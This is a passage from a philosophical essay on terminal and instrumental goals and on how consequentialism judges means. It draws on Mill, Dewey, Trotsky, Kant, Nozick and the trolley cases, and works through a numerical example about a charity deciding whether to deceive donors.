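Another way to resist the examples is to assign the value to a fact about the object instead of the object itself. Ross held that only facts can be good for their own sake. On his view, the fact that a dress of Diana's exists has value. Her ownership is part of that fact, though not part of the dress, so the fact's value can be intrinsic. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen object that if the existence of the wilderness is valuable, that is because the wilderness itself is valuable. They also doubt that people who cherish the dress must think the world is better for containing it.

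Tucker, in *From an Axiological Standpoint*, defends the move with the example of a friendship between Linus and Sally that is good only if it makes them happy. We could call either the friendship or the happy friendship good, but calling both good would count the same good twice. Tucker attributes the value to the happy friendship because it would be strange to deny that the happy friendship is good.

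This seems right, at least for goals. A goal is a state of affairs that an agent can try to bring about, and a pen is not a state of affairs. A museum curator can aim to preserve Lincoln's pen, and she may want this for its own sake. Her goal is then to preserve a pen that Lincoln used, so a replica would not satisfy it. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen concede that a dress cannot strictly be an end. Their examples cast doubt on the link between final and intrinsic value, but they do not undermine the distinction between terminal and instrumental goals.

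A regress argument like Aristotle's can show at most that a chain of goals has to stop at something good for its own sake. As Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen point out, it doesn't follow that this last thing is good because of its internal properties alone.

### Whether instrumental value adds value to the world

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a chain in which A is good because of B, B because of C, and so on up to Z, which is good for its own sake. Everything from A to Y gets its value from Z and adds nothing to the total value in the world. Suppose Ana works nights to earn wages that pay for her father's operation, and the work, the wages and the operation are good only because they lead to his recovery. If his recovery is worth 100, all four together are worth 100, not 400. If an insurer paid for the operation and Ana could stay at home, the night work and the wages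 would drop out of the chain without any loss of value.

The wages are still good in the sense that Ana has a reason to seek them. But philosophers disagree about when a thing is instrumentally good. If the operation saves her father but leaves him in constant pain, some would call it both instrumentally good and instrumentally bad. Others would call it instrumentally good only if its effects are good on the whole. Some also count an aspirin that ends a headache as instrumentally good because it stops something bad, even if it causes nothing good.

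A thing can also be good because of something else without being a means to it. Suppose a scan shows that Ana's father is healthy. The result is good news, but it does not make him healthy. It has what Tucker calls signatory value. Ana values the result because it indicates that her father is healthy. If she valued it for its own sake, a falsified report would satisfy her too. The result may also be useful, for instance if it spares him a second operation, but it would be good news even if it weren't.

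In the encyclopedia's other example, someone going abroad for a year lends her house to a struggling artist, who could use the time to paint masterpieces but wastes it. We may still want to call the loan good because of the opportunity it gave him. Expected value captures part of this. If he had a one in five chance of producing work worth 50, the loan had an expected value of 10 when she made it, although it led to nothing. But the calculation shows only that lending the house was a sensible choice. It is harder to say whether the opportunity was itself good, even in hindsight, and people who judge by actual results will probably deny that it was.

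A painting can have another kind of value, because it would be good for someone to appreciate it. The *Mona Lisa* would arguably have this value even if nobody ever saw it.

### Means that become ends

People's goals change, and something they first wanted as a means can become an end. John Stuart Mill relied on this in the fourth chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1863). He wanted to show that happiness is the only thing desirable as an end, and he thought the only possible evidence was that people desire nothing else as an end. But some people plainly desire virtue or money for its own sake.

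Mill's explanation begins with money, which we originally value only for what it buys. People associate it with those things until they want it for itself, and the wish to own it can grow while the wish to spend it fades. Mill says the same of power and fame. He thinks virtue also starts out as a way to get pleasure and avoid pain, and that a person can come to love it for itself. Mill concludes that, for such people, money and virtue have changed from means to happiness into parts of it.

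In *Principia Ethica*, Moore ridiculed Mill's claim that money and virtue can become parts of happiness. Mill had defined happiness as pleasure and the absence of pain, so Moore asked whether a miser's coins were part of his pleasant feelings. Mill could reply that the miser's pleasure in owning the coins, rather than the coins, is part of his happiness. But if the miser wants the coins for the sake of that pleasure, they are still a means, and if he wants them whether or not they please him, pleasure is not his only end. Constitutive means, which are part of the end they serve, are common. Putting, for example, is part of playing golf. But if happiness is only pleasure and the absence of pain, coins and virtue cannot be parts of it.

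The objection does not refute Mill's observation about how goals change, or the practical point he drew from it. He noted that the love of money, power or fame can make people harmful to those around them, while nothing makes them more useful to others than a disinterested love of virtue. A utilitarian therefore has reason to encourage people to want virtue for itself, even if its value is entirely instrumental. Virtue would then be a terminal goal for people whose society encouraged it as a means to other ends.

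The psychologist Gordon Allport made the same kind of change central to his theory of adult motivation in 1937. He called it the *functional autonomy* of motives. For example, a man goes to sea to earn a living, later becomes a rich banker, and still longs for the sea. A craftsman works carefully at first because his job depends on it, and continues to do so when nobody would notice the difference. Allport opposed theories that traced every adult motive back to hunger, sex or some other early drive. He compared a mature motive to a tree that grew from a seed but no longer gets nourishment from it.

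Allport cited an experiment in which rats whose ears had been treated with an irritant kept scratching more than usual long after the irritation had healed. This is weak evidence that means become *ends*, because the rats may only have acquired a habit. Mill had already warned that people can will from habit what they no longer desire, and Allport himself later distinguished repetitive habits and addictions from the interests and values that a person regards as part of who he is. The banker's longing for the sea is a better example, but a critic could say that he misses the excitement and wants the sea only as a way of getting it. If he were offered the excitement without the sea and refused, that explanation would look less likely.

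The AI researcher Richard Ngo compares goals to genes to question whether the division into terminal and instrumental goals describes people well. Suppose genes were sorted into "instrumental" ones, which help an organism to reproduce, and "terminal" ones, which the others exist to pass on. The genes for chlorophyll have no special status, though they might look terminal because they hardly change over the generations and other plant genes evolve in ways that help to spread them. They hardly change because they came early, many later genes now depend on them, and replacing them would break too much. Ngo thinks that human values grow in a similar way. People begin with a few goals and find strategies for achieving them. These strategies become goals in their own right, which then lead to further strategies.

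This explains why some goals are so hard to give up, but a goal can be entrenched without being terminal. Suppose Ana has arranged her childcare, rent and sleep around the night shift. Quitting would upset all of it, but she may still dislike every hour and want only the pay. Someone else can try painting once on a whim and love it for its own sake from then on, although nothing else in his life depends on it. Whether a person's other goals depend on something is therefore a separate question from whether he wants it for its own sake, even if one often leads to the other.

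Ngo's account also leaves open whether it is good for strategies to turn into goals. A charity that hires fundraisers may come to put its income ahead of the people it set out to help. Its founders would have good reason to prevent that, just as a person might regret having become a miser.

### Whether final ends are useful

Harry Frankfurt, in "On the Usefulness of Final Ends" (1992), argued that final ends are themselves useful, because we need them for the activity they make possible. Someone with no final ends would have nothing to do that mattered to him, because no activity can be useful unless it serves some end. He would be bored, and Frankfurt regarded deep boredom as a threat to the life of the mind as well as unpleasant. In Aristotle's picture, means get their value from their ends. Frankfurt thought that ends also get some of their value from their means, because an end is valuable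 partly for the worthwhile work that goes into pursuing it.

In "Choosing Ends" (1994), David Schmidtz described a kind of goal that people can achieve only by acquiring other goals. He called it a *maieutic* end, from the Greek word for midwifery. For example, a school-leaver may want a career to devote herself to. She chooses medicine, and after some years she cares about her patients' health for its own sake, although she first took up that goal in order to have something to care about.

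The doctor cares about her patients' health for its own sake, even though coming to care about it served her earlier goal of having a purpose. If she wanted her patients to be healthy only in order to have a purpose, a patient's death would be no loss to her as long as she could find an equally absorbing career in law. Ana's goal may likewise give shape to a difficult year, but that isn't why she wants her father to recover. She would be delighted if he got better tomorrow, even if that left her with nothing to do.

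The benefit that Frankfurt and Schmidtz describe usually depends on wanting the end for itself. A person who keeps checking whether a cause is making her life meaningful has not yet committed herself to it. So a terminal goal can be useful to have without being an instrumental goal, and someone can have an instrumental reason to *acquire* a terminal goal, although she can't always do so by deciding to.

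### Dewey on revising ends and means together

Frankfurt and Schmidtz keep the distinction and show that the same end can be both terminal and instrumental. John Dewey, in *Theory of Valuation* (1939), attacked the idea that people settle their ends first and look for means afterwards. He argued that we form an end only when something is wrong or missing, and that we can't tell whether the end is worth having until we know what it takes to reach it. He called this provisional aim an *end-in-view*. It guides what we do next, and we revise it as we learn what we must give up for it and what else it brings.

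Aristotle's doctor takes healing as given and deliberates only about how to produce it. Dewey's doctor starts without a complete idea of health to aim at. He examines the patient, finds out what is wrong, and forms an idea of what being well would mean for this person. Ana might similarly begin by wanting her father to recover, then learn from the surgeon that the operation would add two years to his life but that he would spend most of them in hospital. She may decide that she wants him to be comfortable at home instead. Her end would have changed even though she learned only facts about the means and their effects.

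Dewey illustrated the opposite mistake with Charles Lamb's comic story about the origin of roast pork. A house burns down with some pigs inside, and the owners discover that roasted pig tastes delicious. From then on, villagers burn down houses whenever they want pork. Dewey said this would not be absurd if an end's value were entirely independent of the means. They consider only one result of the fire and ignore the rest. Dewey had made a similar complaint a year earlier in an exchange with Leon Trotsky about revolutionary violence.

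The story shows the mistake in giving each end a fixed value and pursuing it without considering what would be lost, but it does not refute every theory with terminal goals. Yudkowsky's simple decision system attaches utility to whole outcomes, so it would rank "pork and a house" above "pork and no house" and look for a way to cook the pork without losing the house. Ana's change of mind is harder to describe this way. If she always wanted her father's comfort more than two extra years in hospital, the surgeon only corrected her beliefs, and her utilities stayed the same. But she may have had no settled preference until she had to think about it. In that case no fixed utility function describes her from the start, and Dewey's account fits her better.

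Dewey also held that every end, once reached, becomes a condition of what happens next. For example, the recovery that ends Ana's search for money creates new problems about who will look after her father. He concluded that nothing is an end absolutely. Monroe Beardsley later went further and denied that anything has value for its own sake. He argued that even if something did, we could never know it, so its having such value could play no part in our reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that even if we could not know whether a thing has such value, it would not follow that nothing does.

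Dewey's argument is easier to answer for goals. Ana can want her father to recover without wanting it for the sake of the further effects his recovery will have. She might revise the goal next week, and it might lead to other goals, but today she wants him to get well and would want it even if nothing came of it. The argument gives her a reason to hold the goal provisionally and to consider what she gives up in pursuing it, but it doesn't make the goal a means.

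## How consequentialism judges the means

Suppose Ana takes the money for her father's operation from the till of the shop where she works. A consequentialist judges her act by everything that happens if she takes the money, including her father's recovery, the theft itself, the owner's loss and the suspicion that falls on the other staff. Consequentialists therefore evaluate means as well as ends. Most of them deny only that being a theft or a lie counts against an act independently of how good or bad the outcome is.

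Consequentialism counts the act itself as part of the outcome, even though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts an act's consequences with its "intrinsic nature". An act is an event and can be good or bad like any other. An operation without anaesthetic hurts the patient while it is happening, and a consequentialist includes that pain in the total. A deontologist can accept the total and still say that an act is wrong because of the kind of act it is.

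The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that actions matter to a consequentialist because they are among their own consequences. One popular argument for consequentialism is therefore mistaken in holding that only results matter because actions are soon over and only their results remain. The encyclopedia adds that results don't last either, since pleasures pass as quickly as actions do.

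The outcome also includes much that the agent wasn't aiming at. Peter Vallentyne (2006), in *Consequentialism*, imagines helping a child with her homework. She grows up to be president and averts a nuclear war, and as a result a certain island still exists a thousand years later. The island's survival is a consequence of helping her. Likewise, Ana must count the owner's loss even though she was thinking only of her father.

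### Readings of "the end justifies the means"

People often sum up consequentialism as "the end justifies the means", and critics use the same words as an accusation. No moral philosopher defends the slogan if it is taken literally to mean that any end justifies any means. On that reading, Ana could kill the owner of the shop to pay for the operation, or even for a new coat. Consequentialists reject this because the owner's death is part of the outcome.

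The slogan could also mean that a good end sometimes makes up for something bad in the means. For example, Ana may break her promise to meet a friend if her father has to go to hospital that evening. Nearly everyone agrees with this, including Ross and the deontologists who would break a constraint to prevent a catastrophe, so it doesn't distinguish consequentialists from their opponents.

Consequentialists believe that only the whole outcome can justify an act, and only by comparison with the outcomes of the alternatives. They don't think that the end justifies the means if "end" has its ordinary sense of what the agent is aiming at. Vallentyne describes a thief who steals a yacht to get rich by selling it. Its owners are terrorists who had planned to use it to murder thousands, so the theft may have had the best consequences of anything he could have done. If so, it was permissible, though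 his end did nothing to justify it. Ana's end is good, but it doesn't justify robbing the till if she could have borrowed the money.

The critics are still right about something. Vallentyne writes that for an act consequentialist "the ends can justify any means" and that nothing is ruled out in principle. If "Jom" stands for "outcome o would justify means m", this is the claim that

∀m∃o Jom.

Consequentialism implies that for every means, however cruel, some possible outcome would be good enough to justify it. This claim is weaker than the absurd reading of the slogan, ∀m∀o Jom, which says that every outcome justifies every means. Most people accept the weaker claim about lying, but many reject it about torture. They believe in side constraints, which are limits that hold even when breaking them would do more good.

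### Moore's defence of the slogan

In *Ethics in Relation to Conduct*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore claimed that "right" can mean nothing but "cause of a good result". He concluded that the right is the same as the useful, and that "the end always will justify the means". He knew that common sense and a school of moralists disagreed.

Moore argued that when we call an action our absolute duty, we are saying that its value is unique in some way. It can't be the only valuable thing in the world, or the most valuable, because the same would then be true of every other dutiful act. So it must be unique in that the whole world will be better if we do it than if we take any alternative. That depends on the act's effects as well as the act itself, and value in the effects counts just as much as value in the act. An act that is very good in itself can therefore leave the world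 worse than a lesser act would have, and in that case we ought not to do it.

For Moore, the "end" that justifies the means is the total good in the universe, including any good or evil in the means themselves. He applied this to the motto *Fiat iustitia, ruat caelum*, "let justice be done though the heavens fall". Someone who believes it must believe that the just act does more good than the fall of the heavens does harm. Moore allowed that this is possible, but thought that most people who like the motto expect justice to prevent such a disaster. He treated the duty not to murder in the same way. To call it a duty is to make the very bold prediction that no murder will ever do as much good as refraining from it would.

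The argument works only if calling an act a duty is a claim about its value. Ross could reply that Ana ought to pay her brother because she promised to, and that saying so doesn't compare the value of paying him with anything else. Moore's claim about the meaning of "right" also faces a version of his own famous objection to defining "good" as "pleasant", which was that we can always sensibly ask whether something pleasant is good. We can just as sensibly ask whether the act that would do the most good is our duty. Moore later gave up the claim about meaning but still held that the right act is always one with the best results, which is all a consequentialist needs to hold.

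Moore compared an act with everything else the agent could have done. According to *Bentham's Binary Form of Maximizing Utilitarianism*, Bentham compared an act only with not doing it. The two tests can give different results when there are several means to the same end. Suppose Ana steals to help her father, and would have done nothing for him otherwise. She could have borrowed the money, which would have been better than stealing or doing nothing. The theft passes Bentham's test if it does more good than doing nothing, but it fails Moore's. Moore's comparison is better for judging means, since the usual complaint about a harmful means is that someone overlooked a less harmful one.

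### An honest appeal and a deceitful one

A charity is planning its yearly appeal. An honest appeal would do 100 units of good. A deceitful one, with moving stories about children who don't exist, would do 160. It would also harm donors by 30, because some of them would give money they couldn't spare. If a journalist exposed the deceit, people would stop trusting the charity and others like it, which would cost 200. With a probability p of exposure, the expected value of the deceitful appeal is

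160 − 30 − 200p = 130 − 200p.

If the risk of exposure is 25%, deceit is worth 130 − 50 = 80, and the charity should be honest. If the risk is 10%, deceit is worth 130 − 20 = 110, and the charity should deceive. At a risk of 15%, honesty and deceit are worth the same. The verdict changes with the risk of exposure, even though the stories are equally false in each case.

Now suppose the managers think that deceit is bad in itself, and put this badness at 15.

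| | 25% risk | 10% risk | 5% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest appeal | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Deceitful appeal | 80 | 110 | 120 |
| Deceitful appeal, if deceit is bad in itself by 15 | 65 | 95 | 105 |

Deceit is now worse than honesty at a 10% risk of discovery, but still better at 5%, and if nobody could ever find out, it would be worth 115. The managers would have to raise the badness of deceit to 30 for honesty to be at least as good at every level of risk. Even then, a lie that did 200 units of good instead of 160 could still be better than honesty, so counting a means as bad in itself makes it harder to justify but doesn't forbid it.

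Consequentialists usually weigh outcomes by their probability, as the managers do here, so the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it misleading to say that they care only about results. A boss who claims to care only about results usually wants to know whether a gamble succeeded, not whether it was sensible. A consequentialist who judges by expected value would condemn the deceit at a 25% risk of exposure, even if nobody found out. One who judges by actual consequences would have to wait for the outcome. The deceit would be right if it stayed secret, with a value of 130, and wrong if a journalist exposed it, with a value of −70.

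The managers must also show that deceit beats other honest appeals they could make, not just this one. If a better-written honest appeal would do 120 units of good, they should use that, even at a 10% risk. A satisficing consequentialist might be less strict. If 80 units of good is enough, the managers may deceive people at a 25% risk, even though honesty would have done more good. This is awkward for satisficing, because people usually like the view for letting them keep some time and money for themselves, and here it lets them choose a worse means to the same end.

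### Harms that nobody intends

The managers might protest that they intend only to help people in need, and that the donors' losses are a side effect. In a similar case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carol notices that the meat for dinner is rotten but doesn't want to buy more, so she feeds it to her children, hoping it won't make them ill, and it does. She has done nothing wrong if only intended consequences matter, but she has if foreseen or foreseeable consequences count too.

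Leaving out unintended harm would change the charity's decision. Without the 30 units of harm to donors, deceit is worth 160 − 200p, which is more than honesty whenever the risk is below 30%. A consequentialist who counted only intended consequences would have little to say about means, because people seldom intend the damage their means do, except when they need the damage itself, as a blackmailer needs his victim to be afraid.

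The encyclopedia also describes a version of consequentialism that borrows the legal idea of a proximate cause. Suppose I give a friend steak knives, and the pattern on them reminds her of something horrible that her husband did, so she stabs him to death. She acted voluntarily, and most people would say that she caused his death and I did not. On this version, his death isn't a consequence of my gift. But a journalist who exposes a charity's deceit also acts voluntarily. If her decision breaks the causal chain, the calculation leaves out the 200, and deceit is worth 130 whatever the risk. That can't be a good way to plan an appeal, since the managers ought to worry about exposure. Traditional consequentialists avoid the problem by counting everything that would not have happened without the act.

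### Where the badness of a means could come from

The managers who subtracted 15 for the deceit need some reason to think it bad in itself, and hedonists can't give them one. Hedonists think deceit is bad only because of the pain it causes and the pleasure it prevents, and the figures of 30 and 200 already include these. So at a 10% risk, a hedonist has to recommend deceit.

Consequentialists who think that several kinds of thing are good have more grounds for objecting to deception. If knowledge is good for its own sake, or false belief is bad, then deceiving the donors is bad even if they lose nothing by it and never find out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this to explain why lying and breaking promises can be wrong when nobody suffers. Strictly, though, the bad thing is the donors' false belief, which is an effect of the lie. If the donors saw through the stories at once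 and gave anyway, there would be no false belief to count against the lie. The encyclopedia answers that a liar is still trying to deceive someone, and so is attempting something wrong.

A means could also change the value of the end. Some consequentialists explain punishment by Moore's idea that a whole need not be worth the sum of its parts. Punishing a criminal causes pain, but they think the world is better when a crime is punished than when it isn't. The charity's managers might similarly judge relief work to be worth less as a whole when donors were tricked into paying for it, instead of adding up the good done and subtracting 15 for the lies.

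Amartya Sen's *Consequential Evaluation and Practical Reason* (2000) gives consequentialists a more general way to take means into account. Sen distinguishes a *culmination outcome*, which is the final result apart from how it came about, from a *comprehensive outcome*, which also includes the process, the acts people performed and who performed them. In an example from another of his papers, a guest at a garden party would be delighted to get the most comfortable chair, but only if the host leads her to it, because she doesn't want to be the person who rushed to it first. Being led to the chair and rushing to it have the same culmination outcome but different comprehensive outcomes.

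Sen applies the distinction to a scene in the *Mahabharata*, the Indian epic. The warrior Arjuna is about to fight on the just side of a war, and hesitates because he will have to kill people he loves. Krishna tells him to do his duty whatever the consequences. Arjuna does consider the consequences, but he has more to weigh than the deaths and the justice of the cause. He also cares that *he* would be the killer, a fact that appears only in the comprehensive outcome.

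In the charity's case, two appeals might feed the same people while only one deceives anybody. Managers who look at culmination outcomes will see no difference between the appeals. If they look at comprehensive outcomes instead, they can include the deceit in their calculation, but they still have to decide whether to put it at 15 or at some other figure. Arjuna's case raises a further difficulty, because a bystander need not mind as much as Arjuna does that Arjuna is the one who kills. If the outcome is worse from Arjuna's standpoint than from the bystander's, the theory is no longer agent-neutral. Some philosophers think that almost any moral theory can be "consequentialized" in this way, or rewritten as a theory about good outcomes.

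### A utilitarianism of rights

Some consequentialists hold that an act is right if it minimizes violations of people's rights, or if it maximizes the fulfilment of those rights. Robert Nozick called such a theory a "utilitarianism of rights" in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He contrasted it with his own view, on which rights limit what each person may do.

In the weaker version, violations of rights go into the total along with happiness and everything else, as the 15 did for the charity, and a large enough gain can outweigh them. In the stronger version, violations take absolute priority over other harms, so we compare happiness only between acts that violate rights equally badly. Suppose donors have a right not to be deceived, and no other rights are at stake. The charity then has to be honest even if nobody could ever find out and deceit would do 1,000 units of good. The stronger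 version comes much closer to the ordinary belief that some means are never acceptable.

The difference appears when one violation would prevent several. Suppose the charity's managers learn that a gang is about to swindle fifty pensioners, and they can stop it only by tricking one of the gang's honest neighbours into handing over a key. A utilitarianism of rights requires the trick, because fifty violations are worse than one. That may not seem very terrible, but Vallentyne gives a terrible case in which other people are about to torture and kill two innocent people, and the only way to prevent it is to torture and kill one innocent person in a comparable way. If everything else is equal, an act consequentialist has to permit this. It doesn't help to say that torture is an extremely serious violation of rights, because the more serious it is, the stronger the case for having one instance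 of it instead of two.

Agent-neutral theories have this feature whatever they value. If deceit is bad, there is a reason to reduce the amount of deceit in the world, and deceiving someone may be the way to do it. Treating deceit as worse won't satisfy people who find this unacceptable. They want a theory in which Ana's reason not to lie is different from her reason to stop other people lying.

### Motives, rules and other things besides acts

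Means include things that people use as well as things they do. The charity's means might include a fundraising agency, a rule about which stories its staff may publish, a bonus system, and the competitiveness of the person who writes the letters. An act consequentialist directly evaluates only acts. She can judge the charity's decision to adopt the bonus system, because that was an act, but she cannot directly judge the letter-writer's competitiveness, because it is a trait that nobody chose to adopt.

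Philip Pettit and Michael Smith, in "Global Consequentialism" (2000), proposed judging everything directly by its consequences. On their view, the right act is the one with the best consequences, and the same standard applies to motives, rules, character traits and anything else we might assess. Shelly Kagan argued for a similar approach in the same year. He called the things a theory might evaluate "focal points", and thought consequentialists had no good reason to assess just one kind directly and make the verdict on everything else depend on it.

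Global consequentialism differs from rule consequentialism, in which an act is right if it conforms to the rules whose general acceptance would have the best consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls rule consequentialism indirect, because it judges an act by the consequences of something else, and calls global consequentialism direct, because it judges each thing by its own consequences. At a 10% risk, a rule consequentialist might condemn the charity's deceit because a general permission to deceive donors would be disastrous. A global consequentialist can agree that a rule against deceiving donors is the best rule to have, and still say that breaking it this time would be right.

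The verdicts on a character and on an act can therefore conflict. Suppose the charity has a director who is so honest that she couldn't sign the deceitful letter even if she tried. Donors sense this, and their trust lets the charity do an extra 50 units of good over her career. This year the risk of exposure really is 10%, and the charity does 10 fewer units of good because of her honesty. If no other character would have done as much good overall, then hers was the right character to have, even though it led her to do the wrong act.

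A critic will object that this doesn't help the director, who wants to know what to do and can't both keep her honesty and sign the letter. The global consequentialist can reply that how to act and what sort of person to be are different questions, and that it isn't strange for them to have different answers. A driver with the best habits may still lose a few minutes by being cautious on an empty road. It also doesn't follow that anyone should blame the director, because blaming her is a separate act whose consequences here would probably be bad. But the reply does concede that a person with the best possible character will sometimes refuse to use the means that, by the same standard, she ought to use.

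### Trotsky and Dewey on whether the means lead to the end

Somebody had to supply the figures for all these calculations. A manager who wants to deceive the donors will be inclined to put the risk of exposure at 10% rather than 25%, which is enough to reverse the decision. In 1938 Leon Trotsky and John Dewey agreed that only consequences can justify a means, but disagreed about what it takes to show that a means will have the consequences people claim for it.

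Dewey and Trotsky were not personal enemies. As George Novack (1965) recounts, Dewey headed the commission that held hearings in Coyoacán, Mexico, in April 1937 and cleared Trotsky of the charges against him in the Moscow trials. Some people defended Stalin's purges as necessary to preserve socialism. Others said the purges showed what happens when Marxists believe the end justifies the means, and that Trotsky would have done the same in power.

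Trotsky answered them in *Their Morals and Ours*, an essay dated 16 February 1938. He wrote that "a means can be justified only by its end" and that the end has to be justified too. He thought an end was justified if it led to more human power over nature and to the abolition of people's power over one another. He denied that this made everything permissible, and said that revolutionaries may use only the means that *really* lead to human liberation. He approved of lying to Hitler's police. He ruled out means that set one group of workers against another, that try to make the masses happy without their participation, or that replace their faith in themselves with the worship of leaders. He thought false trials and lies to the workers could only prolong Stalin's rule.

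In *Trotsky's Their Morals and Ours, Revisited*, Di Basilio separates the harmless idea that ends are what justify means from the accusation that the Bolsheviks would use any means at all. Di Basilio calls the accusation hypocritical, because bourgeois morality also excuses otherwise unacceptable means when they serve its own ends. Dewey likewise granted that Trotsky easily showed that some of his critics behaved as they accused him of behaving. But the accusation could be hypocritical and still be true, so Trotsky's better defence is his list of forbidden means.

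Some items on that list rest on predictions. Trotsky rejected assassination by lone terrorists on the grounds that theory and experience both showed it couldn't replace a mass movement. He said the question was whether it worked, not what the assassin's motives were, and that in a civil war it would be expedient to blow up General Franco and his staff. His objection to making the masses happy without their participation doesn't seem to rest on a prediction. If liberation consists partly in people running their own affairs, their participation is a constitutive means to it, as putting is to a game of golf, so no leader could bring it about without them.

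Dewey (1938) published his reply in August, in *The New International*. He rejected eternal moral truths and the authority of conscience as firmly as Trotsky did. He objected that "end" can refer either to the consequences that a means actually has or only to the end-in-view of the person who uses it. Dewey thought the slogan got its bad name from people who let the end-in-view justify their means and then felt no need to find out what the means would actually do. Their sincerity makes no difference, because a man can honestly believe that his methods will liberate mankind and be wrong.

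Dewey thought that Trotsky had made this mistake about class struggle. Trotsky wrote that revolutionary morality "deduces" its rules of conduct from the laws of social development, above all from class struggle, the "law of all laws". If he could deduce the means from a law of history, he didn't have to investigate where it led. Dewey compared him to a doctor who deduces the only way to health from a law of biology and looks no further. Even if class struggle were the law of history, it wouldn't follow that it leads to liberation. People can also carry on a class struggle in many ways, and they can only choose between them by looking at the consequences. Dewey accepted that class struggle might be the right means, but he wanted evidence for it.

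The criticism is fairer to some parts of the essay than to others. When Trotsky rejected individual terror, he did appeal to experience, and he wrote that only the experience of the movement, interpreted by theory, could answer such questions in particular cases. But he gave no comparable evidence for his claim that liberation "can be achieved only through revolution". Some invented figures show how much depends on it. Suppose that a revolution is certain to cost 100, has a probability p of producing 1,000, and otherwise produces nothing, while gradual reform is worth 200. Revolution is the better means only if

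1,000p − 100 > 200,

so p has to be more than 0.3. If reform is worth nothing, p need only be more than 0.1. Anyone who says that revolution is the only way has in effect set the value of reform at zero, and Dewey was asking for the grounds.

Reformers need to give the same kind of evidence for the figure of 200. But people will certainly die early in the revolution, while its benefits are distant and depend on a long chain of guesses. A consequentialist therefore has reason to question those who propose violence more closely than the reformers, without supposing that violence has any special moral status.

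It is less clear whether someone acts wrongly if he skips the investigation but happens to choose well. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a door-to-door collector for a group called Tuberculosis Aid, whose pamphlet reveals the group's evil plans on its second page. The householder assumes that the group fights tuberculosis, doesn't care, and gives nothing. If the right act is the one whose reasonably expectable consequences are best, he did the right thing by luck. The encyclopedia also describes a stricter view, on which an act is right only if the agent first reaches a reasonable conclusion about its consequences. Dewey's demand for investigation fits that view better. A revolutionary who deduces his methods from a law of history might choose the best ones, but he would deserve no more credit than the householder.

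## The objection that some means are wrong whatever they achieve

Trotsky and Dewey argued about how to tell whether a means will lead to a good outcome. Deontologists object that some means are wrong even when they do. Vallentyne gives the example of killing one innocent person to stop a terrorist from killing ten. If everything else is equal, the killing has the best outcome, yet many people think it is wrong. Their argument against consequentialism runs:

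- Harming a person as a means can be wrong in a way that the value of the total outcome does not reflect.
- Consequentialism judges an act only by the value of the total outcome.
- So consequentialism leaves out something that can make an act wrong.

Consequentialists accept the second premise as a description of their view, so the dispute is about the first. They already count the killing itself, the victim's pain and his family's grief, so the objector has to say what else could make the killing wrong. The best-known answers are Kant's rule against treating people merely as means, Robert Nozick's side constraints, and the doctrine of double effect.

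### Switch, footbridge and loop

Philosophers often test these answers on the trolley cases, which Philippa Foot introduced in 1967 and Judith Jarvis Thomson extended. In these cases, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people on a track.

- **Switch.** A bystander can turn the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one man.
- **Footbridge.** There is no side track. The bystander can stop the trolley only by pushing a large man off a bridge into its path, which will kill him.
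- **Loop.** The side track curves round and rejoins the main one, so the trolley would reach the five from the other direction. It won't, because a large man is on the side track and his body will stop it.

In each case the bystander kills one person and saves five. A consequentialist who counts only deaths must treat the cases alike. Many people would turn the trolley in Switch and Loop but would not push the man in Footbridge.

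### Treating people merely as means

Kant's formula of humanity requires us to use humanity "always at the same time as an end, never merely as a means". *Never Merely as a Means* points out that this doesn't forbid using people as means. Ana uses the surgeon to save her father, and the surgeon uses Ana to earn a living. Neither wrongs the other, so what the formula forbids depends on what "merely" adds.

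Treating someone merely as a means might mean caring about them only as something useful. Derek Parfit's counterexample is a gangster who regards the woman selling him coffee as he would a vending machine, and would rob her if it were worth the trouble. He pays and leaves. His attitude is ugly, but he does nothing wrong by buying the coffee.

Other Kantians look to consent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Treating Persons as Means*, Onora O'Neill and Christine Korsgaard both ask whether the other person *could* agree to the way the agent is acting. Kant's example is a borrower who promises to repay a loan but doesn't intend to. The lender can't agree to that, because if he knew the plan he would not be making a loan. The charity's donors can't agree to the deceitful appeal either, since it works only if they don't know about the deceit. A mugging victim has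 no real chance to refuse, and the Stanford Encyclopedia's *Treating Persons as Means* gives mugging as a standard case of treating someone merely as a means.

The man on the footbridge could agree to die for the five, since people sometimes do. So if possible consent is enough, the rule does not forbid pushing him. If he must have a real chance to refuse, the rule forbids the push. The man on the side track in Switch has no chance to refuse either, but the bystander doesn't use him. His presence contributes nothing to the rescue, and she would be relieved if he stepped off the track. A plausible version of Kant's rule therefore forbids using people in ways they have had no chance to refuse. It permits turning the trolley in Switch and forbids pushing the man, which matches most people's judgments, but it also forbids turning the trolley in Loop, where the five survive only because the man's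 body is in the way.

### Side constraints

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick treats prohibitions as side constraints. Unlike a utilitarianism of rights, these limit what each person may do in pursuit of any goal, including the goal of fewer rights violations. Portmore similarly defines a moral view as including a constraint against an act if it forbids that act even to prevent two or more other people from each doing something morally comparable.

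Nozick defended side constraints by pointing out that people lead separate lives. Ana may accept a painful injection today to avoid worse pain next week, because she is the one who benefits. But when the man falls from the bridge, there is no larger person who loses one life and gains five. He loses the only life he has, and the rescue of the five does not compensate him. That doesn't yet show that the bystander must let the five die, since each of them also has only one life and nothing will compensate them for losing it.

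A theory can combine constraints with a duty to do good. In what Vallentyne calls constrained act consequentialism, the agent rules out the acts that the constraints forbid, then chooses from the rest an act with good enough consequences. Despite the name, it is a mixed theory, because it sometimes forbids the act with the best outcome. Nozick left open whether people may break a constraint to avert a moral catastrophe.

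Whether a side constraint permits an act in a trolley case depends on what the constraint forbids. A constraint against killing rules out turning the trolley in Switch, while a constraint against using people without their consent allows it. The trolley cases therefore can't test the idea of a side constraint by itself, and Nozick still needs something like Kant's rule to determine which acts are forbidden.

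### Harm that an agent intends and harm she foresees

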